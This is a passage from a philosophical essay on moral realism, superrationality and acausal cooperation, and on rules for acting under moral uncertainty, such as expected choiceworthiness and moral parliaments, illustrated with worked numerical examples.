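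That seems wrong to most people who consider the case. The visitor wants to break the promise and the local wants her to keep it, and learning about the history of the two words would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "wrong" must mean the same thing on both planets, so its meaning can't depend on what regulates its use in the way Boyd supposed.

A realist could answer that some properties are so fundamental that words tend to refer to them even when people use the words imperfectly. David Lewis thought that reference works partly in this way, and philosophers call such properties "reference magnets". If "wrong" refers to the same moral property on both planets for this reason, the two communities are talking about the same thing and at least one is mistaken. Smith says he is tempted by this idea about moral words but does not commit to it.

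Another possibility is that the visitor and the local disagree about what to *do* without having contradictory beliefs. Two people in a car can disagree about whether to turn left while agreeing about where each road goes. This would explain why the visitor and the local keep arguing. If it is the whole explanation, their dispute doesn't show that there is a single property of wrongness for both of them to know about.

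Howard points out that a traveller who is told her conduct is rude by another culture's standards can ignore this, unless she wants to avoid giving offence. People are much less willing to treat "wrong" as the name of a local standard. This shows that they use the word to refer to a standard that isn't local, but not that such a standard exists.

### Choosing between two kinds of "ought"

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) restates the puzzle as a question about our most basic normative words. Suppose the aliens have a concept, *ought\**, that plays the same role for them as "ought" does for us, so concluding that one ought\* to do something normally settles what to do. But it applies to different acts, so that in case 2, say, one ought to keep the promise but ought\* to break it.

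We can't settle the disagreement by saying that the aliens do what they ought not to do, because they can say with equal confidence that *we* do what we ought\* not to do. If we add that "ought" is the better concept to live by, they will reply that "ought\*" is better\*. Any other word we might use to break the tie has a counterpart in their language that favors their side.

Eklund uses the term "ardent realist" for someone who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting, and for whom it isn't enough that our way is correct in our own words. Ardent realists struggle to say what this further favouring could be without using one of the words in dispute.

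One promising reply for her is that a concept's role may fix what it refers to, so that any concept with the role of "ought" must refer to the same property. There could then be no such thing as ought\*. The aliens' word would mean "ought", and they would have false beliefs about promises. Likewise, the people of Moral Twin Earth would be disagreeing about a single property. But she would need to explain how a role in decision-making could determine exactly one property. The reply also wouldn't show which community is mistaken, so the agent would still have to choose between W and D by other means.

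Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), considers what would follow if there were many such properties and all were equally real. His model is geometry. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclidean geometry allows exactly one line through the point that never meets the first. Hyperbolic geometry allows infinitely many. Nobody doing pure mathematics now has to ask which geometry is true, because each correctly describes its own kind of space. (Which one fits physical space is a question for physicists.)

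Suppose ethics is like that. The agent has a complete and accurate list of what she ought to do, what she ought\* to do, and likewise for every other concept of this kind. The list includes the facts that she ought to keep the promise and that she ought\* to break it. A geometer with the corresponding list about parallel lines has nothing left to ask, but the agent still has to decide what to do. She can't solve the problem by adding that she *really* ought to keep the promise, because the list will also include the fact that she really\* ought\* to break it. Clarke-Doane concludes that even if there are moral facts that don't depend on us, they can't settle what to do.

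A realist can object that no question is left over. Asking which of the concepts to act on is the same as asking which one she ought to act on, and the answer is already on the list. If she knows she ought to keep the promise but still wonders whether to, she may be confused or merely reluctant. Constitutivists similarly reply that it is empty to ask for a reason to follow reasons.

The objection may convince someone who lives by "ought" and has no doubts about it. It is less convincing to someone who understands both concepts and sees that an alien could dismiss her remaining question just as quickly, with the opposite result. Clarke-Doane's argument depends much more on the assumption that there really are many such properties, none of them special. Mathematicians have shown that hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is. Consistency supports the assumption much less in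 ethics, where any assignment of verdicts is consistent but a realist thinks that at most one is correct. The realist can accept everything Clarke-Doane says about the list and deny that anything except "ought" belongs on it.

### Disagreement or a different question

The agent could find out whether she and the alien disagree by teaching it her word and learning its own. The alien might then say that it never meant to deny that she ought to keep the promise, only that one ought\* to break it. In that case they were answering different questions. Or it might say that she is wrong about what one *ought* to do, in her own sense of the word. Then they disagree about the same question, and one of them may have noticed something the other missed.

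The test isn't perfect, because people can be wrong about what their own words mean. If a word's role determines what it refers to, the alien can't keep the two questions apart, however sincerely it tries. But the test still helps us assess Yudkowsky's claim that every intelligence should have certain values that only humans are likely to discover. If an alien uses its own "should\*" competently, the human "should" applies to it only in the way that we could measure its planet in miles, and its failure to discover what it should do is no more a failure of reasoning than our ignorance of what we should\* do.

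A conflict can remain even when both sides understand each other. If the agent and the alien made the promise together and must now act together, they can't keep it and also break it. They will have to bargain or one will have to give way, even though neither has said anything false.

If they don't have to act together, the difference matters mainly for what each can learn from the other. If an alien has thought for 150,000 years about what one ought to do, the agent should take its conclusions very seriously. But if it has spent that time thinking about what one ought\* to do, its conclusion that one ought\* to break the promise gives her no reason to doubt that she ought to keep it.

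## Inferring other agents' conclusions from one's own

The agent will probably never meet an alien, so she can't ask it which policy it follows. She might still be able to infer the answer from her own reasoning. Someone who adds up a bill correctly knows what total anyone else who adds it correctly will get. If ethics is like arithmetic in this way, an agent who reasons well can infer that every other being who reasons well has reached the same policy.

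### Hofstadter's letter

The best-known inference of this kind is about a single choice. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a letter he sent to twenty friends for a magazine column in 1983. Each friend had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. Hofstadter would then match that choice against each of the other nineteen and pay the friend in dollars:

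| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. If all twenty cooperate, they get $57 each, and if all twenty defect, they get $19 each. But against any one player, defecting pays more whatever that player does ($5 instead of $3, or $1 instead of $0). Of the first seven friends whose replies Hofstadter describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin.

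Hofstadter thought that nearly all of them had missed a step. His argument goes like this:

1. The players are all rational, face the same situation and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning dictates an answer, each of them will find it, so they will all give the same answer.
3. The only possible outcomes are therefore that everyone cooperates or that everyone defects.
4. Everyone does better if everyone cooperates, so the rational answer is to cooperate.

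He called this *superrationality*. It doesn't require the players to influence each other. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13, they both get 39.

The comparison with arithmetic supports the second step but raises a problem for the fourth. No pupil concludes that the answer is 40 because everyone would be better off if it were. Similarly, a defector can agree that all rational players give the same answer, but say that the answer is "defect" and regret that it is. Hofstadter can reply that, unlike in division, the results of everyone giving an answer are relevant here because the players are trying to get money. That's a fair reply, but it assumes that a rational player treats her choice as settling what the others do, which the defector denies.

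The letter told everyone to get as much money for themselves as possible, which in effect meant following S. (W would require cooperating in any case, because cooperating always raises the total.) Hofstadter and the defectors disagree about which choice is best for the agent, so S is at least two policies, just as W was when Alf had to answer his invitation.

### How likely the other is to do the same

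Real players can't be certain that they will all choose alike. Let p be the probability that the other player does whatever I do. If I cooperate, I get 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so I expect 3p. If I defect, I get 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so I expect p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when

3p > 5 − 4p

which means that p must be greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

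Here p is the probability that my friend chooses as I do, which is easy to confuse with the probability that she cooperates. Suppose I am 90% sure that she will cooperate whatever I do. I then expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so I should defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if my choice is evidence about hers. At the threshold, she has a 5/7 chance of cooperating if I cooperate and only a 2/7 chance if I defect.

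*Causal decision theory* rejects this use of evidence because it considers only what a choice would cause, and my choice doesn't affect my friend's. *Evidential decision theory* accepts it because it recommends the act that would be the best news. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists several other theories that can support cooperation, including functional decision theory, which treats similar agents as running the same procedure and evaluates what that procedure should recommend. The split resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, where more philosophers took both boxes than took one.

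Critics say that evidential reasoning gives terrible advice in other cases. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Most chewers have the gene, so finding that you chew gum is bad news, even though chewing helps. Someone who only wanted good news would apparently not chew gum.

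Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the gene is a common cause of the gum chewing and the abscesses, while similar reasoners agree because they work through the same reasoning, and only the second kind of connection matters in some decision theories. The second is that the gene presumably works by making people crave gum. A woman who decides after reading the medical studies learns nothing about her genes from her decision, because the studies already explain it. The second reply is convincing, but it also means that each of Hofstadter's players can treat their own choice as evidence only about people who decide for the same sort of reasons.

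An agent's own conclusion also stops being useful evidence about other agents' conclusions once she has better evidence. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That player can then learn almost nothing new about the others' choices from her own. Similarly, the agent's colleague has told her that he favours W, so she can't infer from her own reasoning that he must have reached D. The inference could help her only with beings she knows little about, such as the alien.

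### When reasoning selects two answers

Hofstadter's argument works only if reasoning dictates a single answer. Gibbard's two-button case shows why this matters. Suppose the total benefit is 10 if two people both press B, 6 if both press A and 0 if they press different buttons. Act utilitarianism requires each act to produce the best results available. If both press A, each person meets this requirement, since switching alone would reduce the total to 0. But together they produce 4 fewer units of benefit than if both had pressed B.

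In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the American philosopher Donald Regan proved that this fault extends beyond utilitarianism. Consider any theory that judges people only by which acts they perform, and that always gives each person some way of complying. Suppose we also require that the people who comply with it, however many there are, produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. If the other person presses A, pressing B achieves nothing, so the theory has to let me comply by pressing A. The same is true of the other person, so when we both press A, we both comply but together fail to produce the best result. No theory of this kind can therefore meet the requirement.

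Regan's alternative, *cooperative utilitarianism*, applies to how people decide what to do as well as to what they do. Each person should be ready to cooperate with whoever else is willing, find the best joint plan given what the unwilling will do, and do her part. Two willing people who recognise each other press B. Someone who knows that the other person will press A regardless should press A too.

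A superrational agent also presses B. If p is again the probability that the other does as she does, she expects 10p from B and 6p from A, so B is better whenever p is above zero. A causal decision theorist needs a separate estimate of what the other will do, and presses B only if she thinks the other has more than a 3/8 chance of pressing it. If two causal decision theorists each expect the other to press A, both will press A and both expectations will be correct.

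But suppose two options are equally good. Two people who can't contact each other are trying to meet in a town with two equally good cafés and one slightly worse one. Meeting at either good café is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the worse one is worth 2, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Both can work out that "go to a good café" is the best shared plan, but neither can tell from this which café to go to. If each picks a good café at random, they meet half the time, for an expected value of 1.5 each. They would do better if both went to the worse café, since there is only one.

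Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, who use a game with these payoffs, set out conditions under which superrational players are sure to agree:

- The game is symmetric, so the players could swap positions without changing anything.
- Exactly one act is best for everyone if everyone does it.
- Each player is certain that the others have the same beliefs as she has and will choose that act.
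- Each player does what she is certain the others will do.

The third and fourth conditions come close to assuming the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate could defect and get a payoff of 5. The fourth condition rules this out, and Tohmé and Viglizzo acknowledge that it adds a constraint beyond trying to get the highest payoff. Their theorem shows that players who meet the conditions will agree, but it gives a defector no reason to meet them.

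Sometimes the same reasoning should lead people to different acts. In another game from Hofstadter's column, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars if nobody else sends one. If they all send one or all stay silent, nobody wins. The best shared method is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins. A player who knew exactly how the other nineteen had reasoned still wouldn't know who had sent a telegram.

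Two ethical policies could plausibly be equally good. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, agents with different starting points usually ended up with different views. If D and W can both survive careful reflection, an agent who reaches D can infer at most what beings who started with judgements like hers would conclude.

Even if only one policy can survive, she can't use Hofstadter's argument to show that it is D. Her colleague could argue just as well that every rational being must accept W. Each can say "if I have reasoned correctly, everyone who reasons correctly agrees with me", but each still needs to show that they have reasoned correctly.

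### Agents who want different things

With an exact copy of herself, the agent could set p very close to 1. Small differences wouldn't change this much. Oesterheld's examples are a near-copy who is better at basketball, or who gets the same letter in a different font. A difference lowers p if it affects how the two reason about the choice. Oesterheld doesn't think people on Earth are usually similar enough for superrationality to matter much. Even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he wouldn't be nearly certain that the others would choose as he did.

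Different values don't have to lower p, because agents can want different things and still make decisions in the same way. But they change what the agents can infer about each other's conclusions. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who hopes to make it rational for everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about Dennis. If they reason as he does, a player named Dana will come up with "cooperate, unless your name is Dana", and everyone will defect.

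The same thing happens with ethical policies. If the agent reached D by looking for a policy that fits her judgements about promises, she can infer that an alien using her method has a policy that fits its own judgements. But she can infer that the alien has reached D only if she knows that it shares her judgements.

A weak connection can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile if there are many other agents. In Oesterheld's version of the letter, cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, while defecting gives the player $5. Suppose my cooperating makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by r. I can then expect to gain 19 × $2 × r, which is more than $5 if r is above about 13%. With 1,900 other players, r would only have to be above about 0.13%.

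This is why Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason roughly as we do and whom we will never meet. Suppose one of them cares only about reducing suffering, and there is hardly any left where she lives. She could reduce it a little more and create 1 unit of value by her own standards. Or she could support art and science, which she doesn't value, and create 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere. If she supports art and science, that is evidence that distant agents who reason like her will reduce suffering where they live, even though they care more about art.

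This works even if nobody repays anybody. In one of Oesterheld's examples, people on a long list can each take $2 or give $5 to the next person on it. They don't know their positions and can't communicate. If they all reason alike, someone who gives can expect that the previous person gave too, so giving is worth about $5 to the giver.

Case 3 looks very similar. The agent can give up a benefit so that a stranger who will never repay her gains more. Someone who follows S and accepts evidential reasoning might therefore give, which would close part of Sidgwick's gap between self-interest and the general good without appealing to God. But her reason for giving can disappear. If the people on the list learn their positions, the first has nobody before her and takes the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on down the list. Oesterheld thinks they can avoid this if they keep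 to what they would have committed to before learning their positions. W requires her to give whether or not she knows her position, so W and S are still rivals.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) turns the idea into a bargaining model. An agent has nothing to gain by trading with others who share her values, because they already do what she wants. Her gains from trade therefore depend on the probability q she assigns to another agent having different values.

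In one of the examples, there are two kinds of agent with equal resources, and the benefit of spending resources on something grows with the square root of the amount. If every agent devotes a share x of its resources to the other kind's values, the benefit an agent expects from each of the others is

(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x

The best share x depends on q:

| Chance that another agent has the other values (q) | Best share to devote to them (x) | Gain compared with no cooperation |
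|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gains fall much faster than q does, because a smaller q makes the agent less likely to benefit from the other kind and also gives it less reason to give anything up for them. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether the others reason like us can also be treated as a lower probability of finding a partner. Good partners therefore have to reason like the agent but want different things, and they may be rare if beings with very different values also tend to reason very differently.

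### When there is more than one fair bargain

Treutlein shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. But many sets of weights would achieve this, and the cooperators can't discuss which to use.

Suppose only two bargains are possible. Under the first, the agent and the alien each gain 4 compared with no bargain. Under the second, the agent gains 3 and the alien gains 10. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone equal gains, which favours the first bargain. Treutlein thinks a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash might stand out to everyone. That rule picks the bargain with the largest product of gains, which is the second (3 × 10 = 30, compared with 4 × 4 = 16). If the agent follows one rule and the alien follows the other, each makes sacrifices for a bargain that the other isn't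 keeping.

This is the problem of the two cafés again. People usually solve it with a *Schelling point*, an option they choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. For example, drivers in the same country keep to the same side of the road. Jon and Kim could follow local custom when they had to choose between two eligible rules about promises, but the agent and the alien share no customs. Oesterheld compares their position to meeting a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley, where there may be no way to tell which side to pass on.

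Mathematical simplicity might substitute for custom, since aliens presumably know some mathematics. That would help only if one rule were clearly the simplest or best supported, but Treutlein reviews a second well-known rule with its own supporting arguments. Some of the cooperators may also do better by leaving the general bargain and making one among themselves. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, tries to extend superrationality to games in general and remarks that the right standard is unclear, especially when the players are in different positions.

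### Norms that distant civilisations might share

Critch (2023) is more hopeful in *Acausal normalcy*. Critch thinks a civilisation should ask what nearly all civilisations would agree to, because looking for bargains with distant partners one at a time is inefficient. If a norm is common, it stands out as something to agree on, and agreement makes it more common. Critch believes moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

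His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or the fence around a family's yard. The norm is to get consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing. Living things need boundaries to exist, so he expects beings everywhere to find this norm easier to agree on than a rule about following fashion.

Critch also addresses the worry that such reasoning never ends, because each civilisation has to think about what the others think about it. He appeals to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the claim that everyone supports some norm. Suppose we can prove that x is true whenever there is a proof that "if x is provable, then x is true". By the lemma, we can then prove x in six lines. This deals with the regress, but it doesn't select a norm. If people were disposed in the same way to support the opposite norm, the same proof would show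 that everyone supports that one.

A reviewer of the essay agrees that civilisations could cooperate by abstract reasoning, but doubts that human moral philosophy is a good guide to what they would agree on, because it may reflect human peculiarities and the shared norms may depend on circumstances we know nothing about. The reviewer's example is that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, in which case humans have been offending them unknowingly. The reviewer also points out that a very powerful civilisation has less need of others' goodwill, and that it might not count humans among those it has to treat well.

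In a follow-up essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch makes the question more precise. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, and then all the phones stop working. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Now suppose beings from every successful civilisation must say whether an act such as stealing is "good" or "bad", and each is trying to give the most common answer. Critch thinks most would call stealing "bad", partly because norms against stealing help groups of any size to survive and grow. He calls an act *Schelling-good* if "good" would be the most common answer, and stresses that this is different from saying the act is good.

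When a question has only two possible answers, a slight advantage for one could be enough for everyone to converge on it. The difficulty is agreeing on the question. One commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* suggested that some civilisations would split the question of whether stealing is bad in two, and answer that stealing from one's own group is bad but stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger groups, which do better when their members trade than when they steal from each other. Another commenter asked why this would apply to civilisations that can never affect each other. Nobody suffers from breaking the norm in that case, so it is hard to see how survival could favour those who keep it. A third described a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one central intelligence and constantly take resources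 from each other, so stealing might never come up as a moral question for them.

The last objection seems the strongest to me. The Eiffel Tower is a good guess because both friends know Paris and know they have to find a meeting place, but the alien might not be asking about stealing at all.

Even if Critch is right about the answers, they are only judgements about what counts for or against an act when everything else is equal. "Breaking promises is bad" is consistent with D, which never permits breaking a promise, and with Ross's policy, which permits it to prevent a serious accident. That judgement leaves open how many units of good would outweigh a broken promise. The agent and the alien could both answer "bad", and the agent could still keep her promise in case 2 while the alien broke its own for one extra unit.

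## Acting while rival policies remain

If the agent has promised to meet A on Friday, by Saturday she will have either kept the promise or broken it, whether or not anyone has refuted W. She may not need a refutation. People put on seat belts without believing that they will crash, because a small chance of a terrible outcome is reason enough. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat uncertainty about ethical theories the same way, by considering how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is correct.

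### Following the favourite or weighing the stakes

After judging two cases, the agent gave W a probability of 0.24, D 0.64 and S 0.12. Suppose she must now choose between act X, which breaks a small promise and does a lot of good, and act Y, which keeps the promise. Either act would leave her equally well off.

The *choiceworthiness* of an act is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and theories can disagree about how choiceworthy an act is. Suppose act X is more choiceworthy than act Y by 10 according to theory W, less choiceworthy by 2 according to theory D, and equally choiceworthy according to theory S.

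| Policy | Probability | X compared with Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.24 | +10 | +2.40 |
| D | 0.64 | −2 | −1.28 |
| S | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +1.12 |

Under *My Favourite Theory*, she should do whatever the most probable theory requires, which here is Y. The rival rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the probability-weighted total in the last column. She should then choose X, which has the highest total by 1.12.

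Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires more information than a policy contains. D forbids X, but a policy is a rightness function, which doesn't distinguish a trivial wrong from an atrocity. The numbers 10 and 2 have to come from the theories behind the policies.

My Favourite Theory doesn't require such numbers, but its answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose the agent notices that D could be any of three policies, which differ only on whether promises are binding if they were made under threat or to people who have since died. If she divides D's probability equally, each version gets 0.21. W is now the most probable policy at 0.24, so under My Favourite Theory she should choose X, even though all three versions of D forbid it.

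Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of the rule that an agent should follow her favourite theory, the one she finds most probable. They count two theories as one if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can rarely be certain of this, so their favourite theory will usually have a tiny probability. They imagine Tracy, who gives 2% probability to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 theories that differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to the worse off. All 98 forbid what utilitarianism requires, but under the rule Tracy would still have to follow utilitarianism.

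She could instead choose the act that is most likely to be permissible. For our agent that is Y, which both D and S permit, but this rule also ignores the stakes. In another of the book's examples, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them, and she is 50% confident that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal. Giving it all to one patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. If a slight wrong counts as −1 and an extreme one as −20, splitting scores −1 and the alternatives average −10. Splitting the drug seems clearly sensible, even though Susan is certain it is wrong. An agent who handles her uncertainty well may therefore do something that none of her candidate policies permits.

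### Putting theories on one scale

The total of 1.12 is meaningful only if a unit of choiceworthiness on W equals a unit on D. If we divide W's numbers by 10, W still ranks every act and gamble as before, but Y now wins by 1.04.

Some theories have enough in common to suggest a common scale. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether they count animals, it seems obvious that human wellbeing matters equally on both. W and S are similarly related, since S counts the wellbeing of just one person. Suppose that in case 3 giving lowers the agent's wellbeing by 10 and raises the stranger's by 15. Giving is then better by 5 on W and D and worse by 10 on S. Its weighted advantage is 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 10 = 3.2, so she can give to the stranger without having refuted S.

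For theories with less in common, one could use a formula, such as stretching each theory's scale until they all have the same range. This gives strange results when a natural comparison already exists. Suppose a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals. It is worth 100 on a theory that counts only humans, and 500 on one that also counts each animal as half a human. If we shrink the second scale to match the first, the 100 humans count for only 20, so anyone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter much less than she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues recommend a formula that equalises variance, but only for theories that are otherwise incomparable. Tarsney (2017) adds in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that none of the many possible formulas stands out.

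The agent might admit she doesn't know the right scale and take an average. Suppose she thinks W's advantage for X is equally likely to be 10 or 1, while D's disadvantage stays at 2. The average for W is 5.5, and X wins by 0.04. But she could describe the same uncertainty by keeping W's figure at 10 and making D's equally likely to be 2 or 20. The average for D is then 11, and Y wins by 4.64. To average consistently, she needs a scale that doesn't belong to either theory. MacAskill and colleagues think there is one, because they believe acts have absolute amounts of choiceworthiness. That is a large assumption, and someone who doubts that there are ethical facts has little reason to accept it.

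### Improbable theories with enormous stakes

The figure of −2 for D is also a problem, because D allows no exceptions. If W and D agree about how much wellbeing matters, a broken promise must be infinitely bad on D, and it stays infinitely bad when multiplied by 0.64 or even 0.0001. Someone almost certain of W would then have to let ten people die to keep a trivial promise. She couldn't rely even on that conclusion, because some other improbable theory might make it infinitely wrong to let them die, and expected choiceworthiness is undefined when there are infinities on both sides.

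The same thing can happen with finite stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right, and the room on the left is equally likely to contain four people or nobody.

| Theory | Probability | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
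| Utilitarian | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Strict duty to save anyone found in immediate danger | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the room on the right because of a theory with a probability of 1%. Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median that weights each theory by its probability, which keeps extreme values from dominating the result. But when one theory has more than half of the probability, the weighted median is always that theory's value. Our agent gives D a probability of 0.64, so for her this rule amounts to My Favourite Theory.

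MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since nobody can be completely certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. Their reply shows that the problem isn't unique to ethics, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to do on Friday. They also suggest that two such theories might assign the same badness to the forbidden act, rather than the same value to wellbeing. A broken promise would then be finitely bad on D, and wellbeing would count for almost nothing. This allows a figure like −2, but they admit that it seems more natural to assume that the theories assign the same value to wellbeing.

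### A parliament of theories

An agent can avoid a common scale by imagining that delegates for each theory bargain with each other. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Our agent's parliament would have 24 delegates for W, 64 for D and 12 for S.

D's delegates would win every vote, so they would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe a lottery decides each vote, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the majority really decides. Tarsney calls this a "somewhat ungraceful epicycle", but it gives the delegates a reason to trade.

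Suppose the agent faces a second choice, in which breaking a serious promise would be better by 2 on W and worse by 10 on D. If S's delegates abstain, W's delegates believe they have a 24 in 88 (about 27%) chance of winning each vote.

| Arrangement | Expected gain on W | Expected loss on D |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Break the small promise and keep the serious one | 10 | 2 |

Both groups prefer the deal, so the agent chooses X and keeps the serious promise. Multiplying all of W's numbers by 100 would not change this result, because W's delegates compare the two choices only by W's own standards. A theory with a probability of 1% gets one delegate, no matter how high its stakes are.

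But D's delegates may have to refuse the deal, because D doesn't permit breaking one promise to protect another. The outcome also depends on which choices the parliament considers together, since there is nothing to trade if the choice between X and Y is the only one. Tarsney mentions other versions, including an auction in which each theory gets a budget that matches its probability and bids for control of choices. He finds these approaches more promising than formulas that equalise range or variance, but he doesn't develop them.

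### A rule for choosing between rules

The agent now has several rules for acting under moral uncertainty. My Favourite Theory and the median rule favour Y, while expected choiceworthiness and the two-choice bargain favour X. Each rule has rivals she can't rule out. If she needed a rule because she was unsure about W and D, she now seems to need another to choose between these rules, and so on without end.

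Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns this worry into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An agent may choose an act only if some correct rule permits it and that rule applies to her.
2. Suppose that whether a rule applies to her depends on what she believes about it. If she gives any probability to a rival rule of the same level that forbids the act, she needs a higher-level rule that takes this doubt into account.
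3. At every level, she should give some probability to a rule that forbids the act.
4. So she may never do anything.

Because the conclusion is absurd, Tarsney infers that at least one rule applies to people whatever they believe about it. His argument is about reasoners with unlimited computing power, who could consider every level, but he thinks the result also holds for humans.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone can be uncertain at infinitely many levels. They suggest that an agent go up to the first level at which it has no doubts and follow the rule there. This gives real people an answer, but an agent that has never thought about a level also counts as having no doubts about it. The agent could therefore end the regress by not thinking further.

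A mathematical result by Trammell offers some hope that the levels might come to agree. It requires each level to have a finite number of rules, all scoring acts on a shared scale. Each rule must also give an act a score strictly between the highest and lowest scores it received at the level below, unless those are the same. My Favourite Theory breaks this last condition because it adopts one theory's score and ignores the rest.

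Tarsney's own solution is to stop at the rule for handling uncertainty about W, D and S. He appeals to the *enkratic principle*, which in its simplest form is the principle that a rational person does what she believes she ought to do. For people who are unsure what they ought to do, he interprets this as maximising expected choiceworthiness. The principle applies even to people who are uncertain of it or have good grounds for rejecting it, because in his view practical rationality consists in responding properly to one's beliefs about one's reasons.

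This is convincing about someone who is certain that she has most reason to do X and does Y anyway. It is less convincing as a defence of expected choiceworthiness, because a cautious person who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities doesn't seem irrational. Tarsney's dissertation considers a weaker principle, *stochastic dominance*, which requires an agent to reject an act only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. If we set Y at 0 on all three theories, X has a 24% chance of reaching 10, which Y can't reach, but only a 36% chance of reaching 0, which Y is certain to reach. Neither act dominates the other, so stochastic dominance, the version of Tarsney's principle that is hardest to reject, lets the agent choose either.

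Tarsney has a simpler answer for people who can't do all these calculations. They should stop deliberating when the drawbacks of further thought would outweigh its likely benefits, even if they are still unsure which rule is correct. For example, a customer in an ice cream shop might at first prefer mint chocolate chip, then switch to chocolate raspberry after half a minute's thought. After another ten seconds, he decides that more thought is unlikely to improve his choice, and orders.

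### Weatherson's alternative

The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks that what a person ought to do does not depend on her moral beliefs. If D is correct, the agent ought to do Y, however probable she thinks W is. This view is also called externalism, but it is separate from the externalism about whether moral beliefs motivate people. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Weatherson says that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist", because any theory imposes some standard that a person could sincerely reject. He prefers a standard about what is really valuable to a technical one about managing doubt.

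Weatherson also objects that it is a kind of fetishism to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, instead of about keeping promises and helping people. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares about both. Discovering that something she does is wrong should lead her to start caring about whatever makes it wrong. That seems right, and it explains how someone could change her mind about slavery and then come to care about its victims.

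Weatherson gives a parallel case about self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we are probably imagining that Bob has better things to do with his time. They think that if two routes home were equally long and easy, and only one went past beautiful buildings, Bob should take that one.

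Externalism is most plausible when applied to people with terrible beliefs. Someone certain that he ought to cause as much suffering as possible would maximise expected choiceworthiness by torturing people, and there is clearly a sense in which he ought not to. But an agent who doesn't know whether D is correct can't follow the instruction "do Y if D is correct". Weatherson can fairly reply that an account of what people ought to do can be true even if they can't always use it. His view is about which act is right, whereas expected choiceworthiness is about which act makes sense for someone who doesn't know which is right.

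### Acting before the question is settled

Expected choiceworthiness makes finding the correct policy less urgent, but it doesn't identify that policy. With S fixed at 0.12, X beats Y whenever W's probability is above about 0.15, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly how likely W is. Her colleague, who gives W a probability of 0.69 and D 0.23, should also choose X. They can agree on what to do while disagreeing about which policy is correct, as long as they accept the same rule and scale.

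The rule could itself count as an ethical policy. If an agent's beliefs are part of her situation, "maximise expected choiceworthiness" gives a verdict in every situation where the total is defined. It would then be a rival to D, since it requires X here, and anyone who claimed that it was correct would have to rule out D. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by calling the acts it requires "appropriate" instead of right. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which acts are right.

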